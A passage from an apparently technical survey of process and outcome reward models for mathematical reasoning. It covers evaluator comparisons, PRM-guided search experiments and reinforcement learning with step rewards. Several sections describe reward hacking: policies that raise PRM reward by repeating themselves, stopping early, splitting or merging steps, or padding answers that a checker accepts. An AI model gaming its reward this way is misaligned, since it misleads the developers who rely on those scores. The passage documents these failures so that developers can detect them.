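The OpenAI study supports the argument less directly. It graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and did not measure how often their reasoning was sound. OpenAI wrote that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse, but the study used it only to train evaluators. The negative alignment tax it reported applies only to selecting solutions and excludes the cost of 800,000 labels.

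People and models can also endorse invalid reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models graded the altered solutions. The best, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4% of them, and GPT-5 detected only 51.6%. Yet all nine were right at least 90% of the time when the answer and the reasoning were both good or both bad. PRMs failed in a similar way.

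The 195 adults who graded easier problems of the same kind were 74.5% accurate, but close to chance when a step was missing. Some of these verdicts are debatable, because a solution with a gap may contain no false statement. However, when Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activations produced by the valid answer in open-weight models with those of an invalid one, many verdicts flipped. This means the answer was influencing the judgment of the steps.

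Later training runs test the argument more directly. *FAPO* (2025) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning and found that its accuracy rose steadily while the proportion of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a reward model scored the reasoning against a rubric. Cases in which the policy jumped to the right answer without deriving it fell from 175 to 50, and unverified assumptions fell from 213 to 167. One less serious type of flaw rose from 67 to 118, which the paper attributes to longer derivations. Rewarding the reasoning improved it, as expected under the alignment argument, although the standard for good reasoning came from a model and a rubric instead of people marking each step.

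### Step and outcome evaluators since 2025

The PRM's advantage also appears in later tests of similar evaluators on mathematics, but it does not hold in general. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, training four evaluators from the same base models: a discriminative ORM and PRM, which output a score directly, and a generative ORM and PRM, which write out a check before scoring.

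On GSM8K and MATH, with PRM800K as training data, the discriminative PRM chose better solutions than the discriminative ORM, as in 2023. Both generative evaluators did better still, with the generative ORM slightly ahead. The evaluators were then trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, health and history. There, the discriminative ORM and PRM were about equal, the generative PRM fell behind, and the generative ORM was the best overall. The pattern held for solutions from five generators.

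Lee and colleagues give three explanations. The first is length. If the score of a solution is the product of its step scores, the errors in their logarithms add up. For a solution with $T$ steps, the expected squared error in the logarithm is at least

$$(\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the minimum average variance of the error per step, and $k$ and $\rho$ limit how far errors in nearby steps can cancel. With independent errors of standard deviation 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25. An error of 0.5 in the logarithm changes the score by a factor of about 1.65.

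They also prove that an ORM's error has a limit that does not depend on solution length, but this follows almost directly from assuming that its variance does not depend on length. The product formula does not apply to the discriminative PRM in their experiments, which used the minimum score. The measurements are more persuasive. Both PRMs became much worse than the ORMs at predicting correct answers as solutions grew longer. Across subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller where solutions were longer (correlation −0.61), while the discriminative PRM's gain was almost unrelated to length (−0.06).

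The second explanation concerns solutions that recover from a mistake. Both PRMs did poorly on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. However, the test counted any solution with a right answer as good, so it penalized a PRM for rejecting flawed reasoning. Rejection is a real failure when the solution later corrects its mistake, but a correctness score should be low when the mistake is never corrected. The same experiment also produced a finding similar to the 2022 result. The ORMs became much less accurate when the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so their scores had depended on the steps as well as the answer.

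The third explanation, label quality, probably matters most for interpreting the comparison. Lee and colleagues took the outcome labels from MMLU-Pro's answer key, but the step labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When they deliberately flipped labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM deteriorated sharply. For the generative PRM, they discarded every written check that disagreed with the step labels, which removed many long solutions and left 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM. Their experiment therefore compares the labels that developers can realistically obtain in these fields, and does not show that accurate step labels would be useless there.

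An evaluator that writes out its reasoning may not need step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model write a check of a solution, then a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the final answer. The model received a reward of 1 if the last verdict was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it had written about the steps. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, up from 60.3 before training. The 72-billion-parameter PRM of 2025 had scored 78.3.

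Fan and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the amount of information that the written check $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$. $R$ is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes the check. The first term on the right is the uncertainty at that stage about $D$, whether the answer is correct. The second is the entropy of an event with probability $P_e$, the rate at which the final verdict is wrong. The third is the uncertainty about $D$ that would remain if the step labels were known. If the answer is initially equally likely to be correct or incorrect (1 bit), the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the last term is 0.2 bits, the check must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps.

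The bound concerns information in the text and does not guarantee that the model judges each step correctly. With an older 7-billion-parameter model, outcome accuracy kept improving while error detection peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had found a shortcut. Training raised the model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it wrote out a check before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels alone. On tasks in which agents use tools, where failures often come from something the agent never did, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

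The gain was much smaller for choosing solutions than for finding errors. In best-of-8 selection, the trained model reached 73.3%, compared with 72.8% for the same model with only a prompt, 69.2% for an older kind of PRM trained on rollout labels, and 67.8% for a majority vote. Most of the trained model's lead over the older PRM came from using a capable reasoning model as the evaluator.

Other recent comparisons give mixed results. In *SAPO* (2026), a step evaluator often outperformed an ORM, particularly on code, and the ORM's accuracy declined after an early peak. Step rewards also did better in two training studies. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that small models scored 63.7% on GSM8K with step rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone, and *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that step rewards worked better for agents that analyse data. In the GSM8K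 study, however, a mix of one tenth step reward and nine tenths outcome reward gave only 49.3%, worse than either reward alone, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) found the reverse for diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With eight candidates on MATH, an ORM that chose among finished solutions reached 30.7%, while a PRM reached 20.8% whether it guided the generation or chose at the end. A half-masked text may be harder to judge than the beginning of a solution written from left to right, so this result may not apply to ordinary language models.

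Step feedback should be most useful for proofs, which have no final answer to check. *LeanPRM* (2026) tested two 4-billion-parameter evaluators on proofs, one trained on PRM800K and the other on step labels grounded in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When choosing among 16 proofs, the PRM800K evaluator picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. It accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct. The evaluator trained on Lean-based labels did modestly better, picking a correct proof 35.9% of the time, but it scored 8.1 points lower than the PRM800K evaluator on ProcessBench.

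## Search experiments with the model and the evaluator held fixed

In a search experiment, researchers freeze the policy and the PRM and change only the procedure that uses the scores. A change in accuracy then reflects how the procedure allocated computation. Most of these experiments compare best-of-N, in which the PRM scores only finished solutions, with a search that prunes unfinished ones. The search can outperform best-of-N only if the scores of unfinished solutions are informative. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because keeping high-scoring prefixes also changes the mix of text the PRM scores.

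### Counting the cost

Search procedures differ in how much text the policy generates, so comparisons between them mean little unless the budgets are equal. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* counts one complete sampled answer as one unit. Best-of-16 uses 16 units, and so does a beam search with 16 candidates per step, since both generate about 16 versions of each step. Three-step lookahead search uses four units per beam, so a budget of 64 allows only 16 beams.

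This count leaves out delay and the compute used to run the PRM. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, therefore separate total tokens from sequential tokens, which the model has to write one after another. Sixteen independent solutions of 1,000 tokens each take 16,000 total tokens but only 1,000 sequential ones, because a machine with enough memory can write the solutions in parallel. A beam search has to wait for the slowest candidate after every step.

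### Gains in 2024

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* used a PaLM 2 model and 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The team first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors, perhaps because GPT-4 had written that dataset's solutions, which differ from PaLM 2's. They switched to a PRM trained on rollouts from their PaLM 2 model.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards the maximum of 256, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

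Averaging over all the problems obscures a strong effect of difficulty. The team sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. In the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

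On easy problems, many samples are already correct, so search can add little, and each round of pruning is another chance for a flaw in the PRM to determine the result. Some of the solutions search found ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, the policy seldom writes a correct solution unaided, but an imperfect PRM score can still steer it towards one.

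The team nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 generations by choosing the best method for each difficulty group. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, which is 128 times the budget of 16. A developer could therefore use a quarter as many generations if the difficulty were already known.

Setlur and colleagues reported larger gains with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their beam search ranked prefixes by the policy's chance of success plus a weighted term for progress under a best-of-4 prover. It was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model for the same computation. It matched best-of-128 with 1.5 to 5 times less computation according to the paper's summary, and up to 10 times less according to its detailed results.

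This comparison changes the evaluator as well as the search. When the team used the new scores only to rank finished solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by about 4% over the ORM at $N = 128$, so part of the gain came from better ranking. The effect of the progress term is clearer when two beam searches are compared. The search that included the term was eight times as efficient as the one guided by success scores alone.

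The experiments also support the theory that a prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every beam size. For the 27-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the policy itself.

### Pruning can lose problems that sampling would solve

A search can fail because no correct solution survives or because the evaluator picks a wrong one at the end. To isolate the first kind of failure, researchers measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the $N$ solutions is correct.

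*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared the coverage of PRM-guided search with that of independent sampling. Guided search was more than 20% ahead with one solution per problem but about 5% behind with 32, and the decline was worse on harder problems.

This reversal is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. If each independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time, 32 attempts include at least one correct solution 97% of the time. A search that discards every viable prefix on one problem in ten cannot solve more than 90% of problems, however many solutions it generates. The solutions in a beam also share their early steps, so they often fail together.

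Setlur and colleagues found the opposite for their combined score. It gave higher coverage than independent sampling or beam search guided by success scores, probably because the progress term keeps more varied prefixes in the beam.

### Twenty-three problem sets and one PRM

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested many search procedures on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the PRM was Zhang and colleagues' filtered 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives each procedure's average accuracy across the sets, how much text the policy wrote, and how often the procedure reached a final answer.

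| Procedure | Accuracy, % | Tokens written, millions | Finished, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples, at least one right | 79.8 | 82 | 98.2 |
| Best-of-8, by last score | 72.7 | 82 | 98.2 |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4 | 82 | 98.2 |
| Beam search, four beams | 71.9 | 210 | 96.5 |
| One beam, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 56 | 97.9 |
| One beam, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 187 | 98.2 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 | 97.8 |
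| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 | 652 | 52.7 |

Both searches had a larger budget than best-of-8, yet neither was more accurate. Beam search generated 2.6 times as much text as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search generated 11 times as much. The differences in accuracy between the three methods were not statistically significant, so the extra text brought no measurable benefit, but the result does not show that search made the answers worse.

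The gap between 79.8% and 72.7% means that for about 7% of problems, the policy generated a correct answer but the PRM scored a wrong one higher. Majority voting reached 71.4%, so the PRM achieved only 1.3 points of a possible 8.4-point improvement over voting. Part of the gap between 79.8% and 72.7% is due to luck, since eight random guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question include the right answer 90% of the time. The gap was 16 points on MMLU-STEM, which uses such questions, and only 4 points on MATH.

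Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, reached a final answer only about half the time. Short prefixes probably tend to score well because they contain fewer steps that could be wrong, so the search would keep returning to the early steps. A variant that favoured deeper prefixes still reached a final answer only 57.1% of the time.

The average for Monte Carlo tree search is misleading because the search scored only 31.7% on MMLU-STEM, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Excluding that benchmark, the tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. In this version of tree search, the policy completes the solution from each new prefix, and the search uses the PRM's score for the finished solution. The search therefore doesn't use the early scores, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the tree searches.

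Raising the number of candidates for each step from 6 to 20 more than tripled the amount of text generated and slightly lowered accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a rule that stops sampling when the expected improvement in the best score no longer justifies another sample. Accuracy with this rule reached 71.4% at most. Both results suggest that the scores limited accuracy, since finding higher-scoring steps did not produce better answers.

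To see how the scores failed, the team measured their correlation with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a trace and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They concluded that the PRM estimates the value of early prefixes poorly.

The decline alone is weak evidence for this, because even a perfect success score correlates less with the outcome earlier in a trace. For a perfectly calibrated score, the correlation is the standard deviation of the score divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose half of the early prefixes have a 0.6 chance of success and the other half have 0.8. The correlation is then only $0.1/0.46$, or about 0.22, although every estimate is exact. Once the trace contains the final answer, a perfect score would have a correlation of 1.

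The figure of 0.5 near the end is therefore more damaging than the drop to 0.37. Part of the shortfall arises because Zhang and colleagues trained this PRM to find invalid steps, so a flawed solution with a right answer lowers the correlation even when the PRM judges it well. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other sets. The last score's correlation was 0.71 on MATH and 0.31 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

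### Keeping prefixes that differ

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search, their rule of keeping prefixes that score well and differ from one another. The policies were a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and Phi-3.5-mini, each paired with the same 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Each method could generate 16 or 64 solutions in parallel. In the guided searches, each round of pruning kept a quarter of that number, and the policy generated four continuations of each prefix kept.

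The rule measures how similar two prefixes are by comparing the PRM's internal representations of them. It sets the size of the penalty based on how much the scores vary within a trace. The selection added about 0.3% to the running time. The table shows the accuracies at the larger budget.

| Policy and problems | Best-of-64 | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
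| Qwen, MATH-500 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Phi, AIME 2024 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Phi, AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

Across both budgets, maximin search had the best result in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17 to 35% over PRM-guided beam search, but the accuracies they publish give smaller gains. Calculated from those accuracies, the average gain for Qwen is 28% with a budget of 16 and 3% with a budget of 64, and for Phi it is 26% and 9%.

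The AIME results largely determine these averages. Each edition has 30 problems, and the team ran each three times. With Phi and a budget of 16, accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which means eight right answers in 90 attempts instead of four. In percentage points, the average gain was about 2.1 over PRM-guided beam search and about 1.4 over best-of-N. The gains over best-of-N ranged from 0 to 4.5 points, with five ties. The gains on MATH-500 are more reliable because that set has 500 problems. Maximin search beat best-of-N there in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

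The team also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. If the original scores lay between 0 and 1, as PRM scores usually do, noise of that size would destroy almost all of the ranking. Ordinary search still kept five sixths of its accuracy, which suggests that most of its success came from the policy rather than from pruning.

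### Changing the scorer

Researchers can also keep the policy and the search fixed and replace the evaluator. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) did this in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, using three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,975 questions of MR-Ben. One scorer was a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. The other used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the policy finds the text, and gave more probable text a higher score. The table shows how accuracy changed when the beam width rose from 1 (no selection) to 4.

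| Policy | Scored by perplexity | Scored by PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The same search helped with one scorer and had no effect or did harm with the other. But a width of 4 means 16 candidates at every step, and the baseline was a single sample, so the gains do not show that the search would beat best-of-16.

In their beam search tests, Gan and colleagues also varied the number of continuations per beam, and their evaluator's lead grew as that number rose. With twelve continuations, the 4-billion-parameter version of their evaluator was 4.9% ahead of one trained only on outcome labels, on both MATH-500 and a set of Chinese examination problems. Evaluator quality seems to matter more in a wider search, as the theory of noisy selection would suggest.

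### Models that reason at length

The experiments so far used policies that write short solutions. Models trained to reason at length may write thousands of tokens, abandon an approach and start again, so their early text predicts the final answer less reliably.

Agarwal and colleagues tested beam search on eight open models, six of them reasoning models, using AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. The beams kept the text to which the model assigned the highest probability, without using a PRM. Wider beams never improved accuracy; it fell sharply with more than two beams for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and stayed flat or declined for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. This agrees with the perplexity experiment but doesn't show how a trained evaluator would perform.

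Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, used a trained evaluator that scores each step from the policy's internal activations at the end of the step instead of from the text, so it needs much less compute than a PRM that is itself a language model. Their method, Gambit, keeps a fixed number of traces running. At regular intervals it drops those with the lowest average scores and starts the same number of new branches from those with the highest. A trace must reach a minimum length before it can branch, because early scores are noisy. At the end, a vote weighted by the scores picks the answer.

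A test on one hard AIME problem shows why this can work. Yang and colleagues paused 64 traces midway and generated 64 continuations of the highest-scoring one. Of these, 87.5% were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent attempts. On another problem, the share of correct answers rose from 1.6% to 39.1%. These are selected examples, and Yang and colleagues warn that committing to a single prefix can also produce confident wrong answers.

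Across whole benchmarks, the gains were smaller. Gambit beat methods that drop weak traces without replacing them by up to 6.7 points on HMMT 2024, a university-run contest, and 3.3 points, or one problem, on AIME 2025. It also used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than independent sampling. For developers whose sampling runs last for hours, using fewer tokens may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

### Why the results differ

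Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In Joo and Klabjan's results for Phi on MATH-500, PRM-guided beam search reached 66.4%, which is 20.6 points above a single answer, 13.4 points above a beam ranked by the model's own probabilities, and 0.6 points above best-of-64 with the same PRM. Dalal and colleagues' favourable results use a single answer as the baseline, while Cinquin and colleagues use best-of-N with the same PRM. Best-of-N is the right baseline for judging whether scores on unfinished solutions help, because it already benefits from the PRM's scores on finished ones.

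How difficult the problems are for the particular policy explains another part. The Qwen model in the study of 23 problem sets solved over 90% of the problems in several sets with best-of-8, which left little room for search to improve the results. In Joo and Klabjan's experiments with a budget of 64, ordinary guided search beat best-of-N on all four problem sets with Phi and on none with Qwen, which was stronger on MATH-500 and AIME. This fits the 2024 finding that search helps on problems of medium difficulty. But guided search's advantage with Phi appeared at the larger budget, whereas beam search in the 2024 study lost its advantage as the budget grew, so no simple rule about budgets fits both results.

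Pruning did the most harm on hard problems in the coverage results and on easy problems in the 2024 study, but these findings only seem to conflict because the measures differ. On an easy problem, nearly any procedure will produce at least one correct solution, so coverage can hardly fall, and the harm appears when the PRM picks the answer. On a hard problem, correct solutions are rare, so discarding one viable prefix can remove the only route to the answer.

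Depth increases the number of pruning decisions and makes the early ones less reliable. The two procedures that worked best under these conditions avoided early scores, Monte Carlo tree search by completing each solution first and Gambit by waiting. How well the evaluator scores the policy's own text matters throughout. The PRM trained on PRM800K failed with PaLM 2 even though people had labeled its training data, and the PRM of Zhang and colleagues did well on ProcessBench but gave search no measurable benefit over best-of-8.

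### Measuring where the effort goes

Developers need to measure more than final accuracy to find out which of these problems affects a system. The measure that takes the least compute is the gap between best-of-N accuracy and coverage on the same samples. If coverage is 80% and best-of-N reaches 73%, a better evaluator could gain up to 7 points, while the other 20% of problems need a better policy, more samples or a search that reaches new solutions. Comparing the search's coverage with that of independent sampling, using the same compute, then shows whether pruning helped the search reach new solutions or discarded ones that sampling would have found.

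The correlation between score and correctness at each depth shows when the scores become good enough to use. It is best to calculate this correlation separately for each question, because a PRM can get a high pooled correlation just by giving high scores on easy questions, which doesn't help a search choose between two partial solutions to the same question.

Score margins, the gaps between the scores of the top two candidates, can be measured without known answers. In one set of biology questions, Dalal and colleagues found that these scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections by perplexity. In one case, the search chose a wrong path over a right one because of a difference of 0.009. Margins depend on the scale of the scores, so they are useful for comparing settings of one scorer but not different scorers. A short trial comparing search widths of 2 and 1 is a more direct check.

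The most direct measure of pruning is the rate at which it discards viable prefixes. A developer can estimate it by letting the policy finish some of the discarded prefixes and checking the answers. The quantity of interest is

$$\Pr(\text{no kept prefix leads to a right answer} \mid \text{at least one candidate does})$$

at each step. Joo and Klabjan's theory turns on this kind of loss, but their experiments report only accuracy. The estimate needs care, because a search usually discards more prefixes than it keeps, and the larger group has more chances to produce a lucky completion. For a policy that can recover from almost any prefix, nearly all of them are viable and the rate says little.

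Comparing average success rates avoids both difficulties. Suppose completions from all 16 candidates are right 40% of the time, and completions from the four that the search keeps are right 50% of the time. Pruning at that step has raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If completions from the four are also right only 40% of the time, the PRM did no better than random choice, and pruning at a later step would be better.

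## Reinforcement learning experiments with step rewards

Training changes the policy, so by the end of a run the PRM may be scoring text quite unlike what it scored at the start. A rising average score can mean that the policy is reasoning better or that it is producing more steps that the PRM overrates. Researchers therefore record several other quantities during training and compare the curves.

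### How to recognize reward hacking

True accuracy on problems with known answers is the main check. If the PRM reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, training is reinforcing something other than good solutions. Solution length and the number of steps help to show what that is. Researchers also measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

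$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This distance is 0 when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy produces more solutions that the starting policy would rarely produce. A slow rise is normal, but a sudden jump together with a sharp change in length usually means the policy has switched to a different kind of answer.

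| What the policy has learned | PRM reward | Accuracy | Length | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To solve more problems | Rises | Rises | Varies | Varies |
| To repeat itself | Rises | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| To stop early | Rises | Falls | Drops sharply | One or none |
| To split its steps | Rises | May still rise | May rise | Rises |
| To write everything as one step | Rises | May hold | May hold | One |

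These curves don't show whether the steps are valid. In the *FAPO* run described earlier, accuracy rose steadily while about 30% of right answers still came from flawed reasoning. The experiments below report final-answer accuracy or task scores, but unlike the 2022 DeepMind study, they don't report trace error for the trained policy.

### Training on progress

Before late 2024, PRMs with automatically generated labels had improved on outcome rewards in training by only 1 to 2%. Setlur and colleagues obtained a much larger gain by rewarding each step's progress under a separate prover as well as the final answer. Their policy needed about a sixth to a fifth as many sampled solutions to reach the same accuracy as one trained with an ORM, and its final accuracy was over 6% higher.

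The trained policy also did better when it had several attempts at a problem. Setlur and colleagues report an eightfold improvement, presumably in the number of attempts needed for the same chance of success. The trained policy solved some problems that the starting policy had failed to solve even with a very large number of samples. This fits their argument that progress rewards help exploration, since a policy that only became more consistent on problems it could already solve would not have solved these.

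Training made steps more common when they improved the prover's chances of reaching the correct answer, whether or not the steps were correct. Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, and that step rewards should be designed to improve final-answer accuracy. Under their rule, the step that contains $100 = 4 \times 24$ could earn a positive reward if it raised the prover's chances. Final-answer accuracy is the right test of their claim, but it is weak evidence that the trained policy reasons soundly.

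### PRIME: a PRM that changes with the policy

The prover-based PRM stays fixed while the policy changes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a fixed reward model will eventually fail, because the policy increasingly produces text unlike the reward model's training data. Updating an ordinary PRM would require new step labels in every round, either written by people or estimated from about ten times as many rollouts. Their method, PRIME, updates the PRM using only the outcome of each solution, which training already has to check.

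PRIME obtains step rewards by comparing two language models. One is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, $\pi_\phi$, starts out identical and learns to serve as the PRM. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.05 in the experiments. If $\pi_\phi$ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it 0.3, the reward is $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is −0.035. A token that both models find equally likely earns nothing, so filler has no automatic value.

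The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Training converts this score into a probability and adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until the probability predicts whether the solution was right. To raise the score for right solutions and lower it for wrong ones, $\pi_\phi$ has to give the tokens that distinguish right solutions a higher probability than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, which makes their rewards positive.

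The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows that training an ORM written in this form also produces a PRM. Adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement, which is partly to be expected, since those labels were also estimates of how often a prefix leads to the right answer.

In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers or tests the code. PRIME drops problems that were too easy or too hard, updates $\pi_\phi$ on the remaining solutions, and credits each token with a combination of its later token rewards and the result for the whole solution. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model this way and compared it with the same model trained on outcomes alone.

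| Test | Before training | Outcomes only, 240 updates | PRIME, 240 updates | PRIME, 592 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
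| Average | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 43.9 |

PRIME matched the outcome-only model's final score after 80 updates and was 4.1 points ahead on average after 240. The paper's headline improvement of 15.1 points compares the last column with the first, so it includes what the policy learned from outcomes. Two other headline figures, 2.5 times the sample efficiency and a gain of 6.9%, come from the curves of correct answers during training.

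Cui and colleagues also tried a PRM trained beforehand on extra rollouts, both keeping it fixed and updating it during the run. A PRM that started as a copy of the policy and learned during the run did better than either version. Cui and colleagues conclude that updating the PRM is essential. The result also suggests that a PRM works best for training when it learns from the current policy's own solutions, even if it starts with no skill at evaluating them.

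PRIME reinforces success and also whatever wording is typical of successful solutions, so it cannot directly penalize an invalid step that usually leads to a right answer. Cui and colleagues consider a step's correctness ambiguous anyway, because a wrong step can help by ruling out a branch of the search.

### PURE: results and failures

Cheng and colleagues, whose method PURE replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum, trained a PRM on human labels from PRM800K and then kept it fixed. They trained three Qwen2.5 policies under three kinds of reward: answer checks alone, the PRM alone, and the PRM with answer checks on about a tenth of the problems.

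With the PRM alone, PURE performed about as well as training on answer checks, in 30% as many training steps. The *Logs of PURE*, published with the project, give average benchmark scores of 48.3% for answer checks alone, 49.3% for the PRM alone and 53.3% for both together. The model trained on answer checks alone had the highest rate of right answers during training but the lowest benchmark average, so a curve of right answers can mislead if it is measured on the training problems.

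Training with ordinary summation failed quickly. By step 30, every recorded measure had changed sharply. By step 80, the benchmark average had dropped to about 30%, well below the 39.5% the model scored before any training, and it kept falling. Only the rule for crediting steps differed between the runs, which is good evidence that the rule caused the failure, at least with this PRM.

Cheng and colleagues saw the three forms of reward hacking described earlier: plans without solutions, whole solutions written as a single step, and replies with no substance.

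Answer checks caused a separate failure. The checker read only the final answer, so it sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive solutions that contained the right answer. Training on these solutions could ruin the policy within five updates.

### Human labels against no labels

Gadetsky and colleagues also used the PURE code for the closest comparison of how two PRMs fail. They trained a supervised PRM and an unsupervised one from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM was trained on the human labels, while the unsupervised one was trained without those labels or the correct answers.

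To train without labels, the team used the language model's existing tendency to judge text. They inserted a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measured how probable the model found those signs. For an error at step $j$, the score is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of the two signs after step $t$. Trying every $j$ shows where the model thinks the first error lies. The judgments were better when the model saw many solutions together, so each training batch placed about 13 of them in one prompt. The PRM then learned to propose error positions that scored well across the whole batch.

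The resulting PRM was far worse at detecting errors than the best supervised PRMs. Its F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench averaged about 48, ranging from 58.3 on GSM8K to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. In best-of-8 selection, it scored 60.1%, against 60.0% for the supervised PRM from the same base model.

The unsupervised PRM did better in reinforcement learning. The team trained three policies on the harder MATH problems for up to 532 updates, with three runs for each reward. The averages below cover MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. A star marks a policy that the team tested at its last saved version before reward hacking began.

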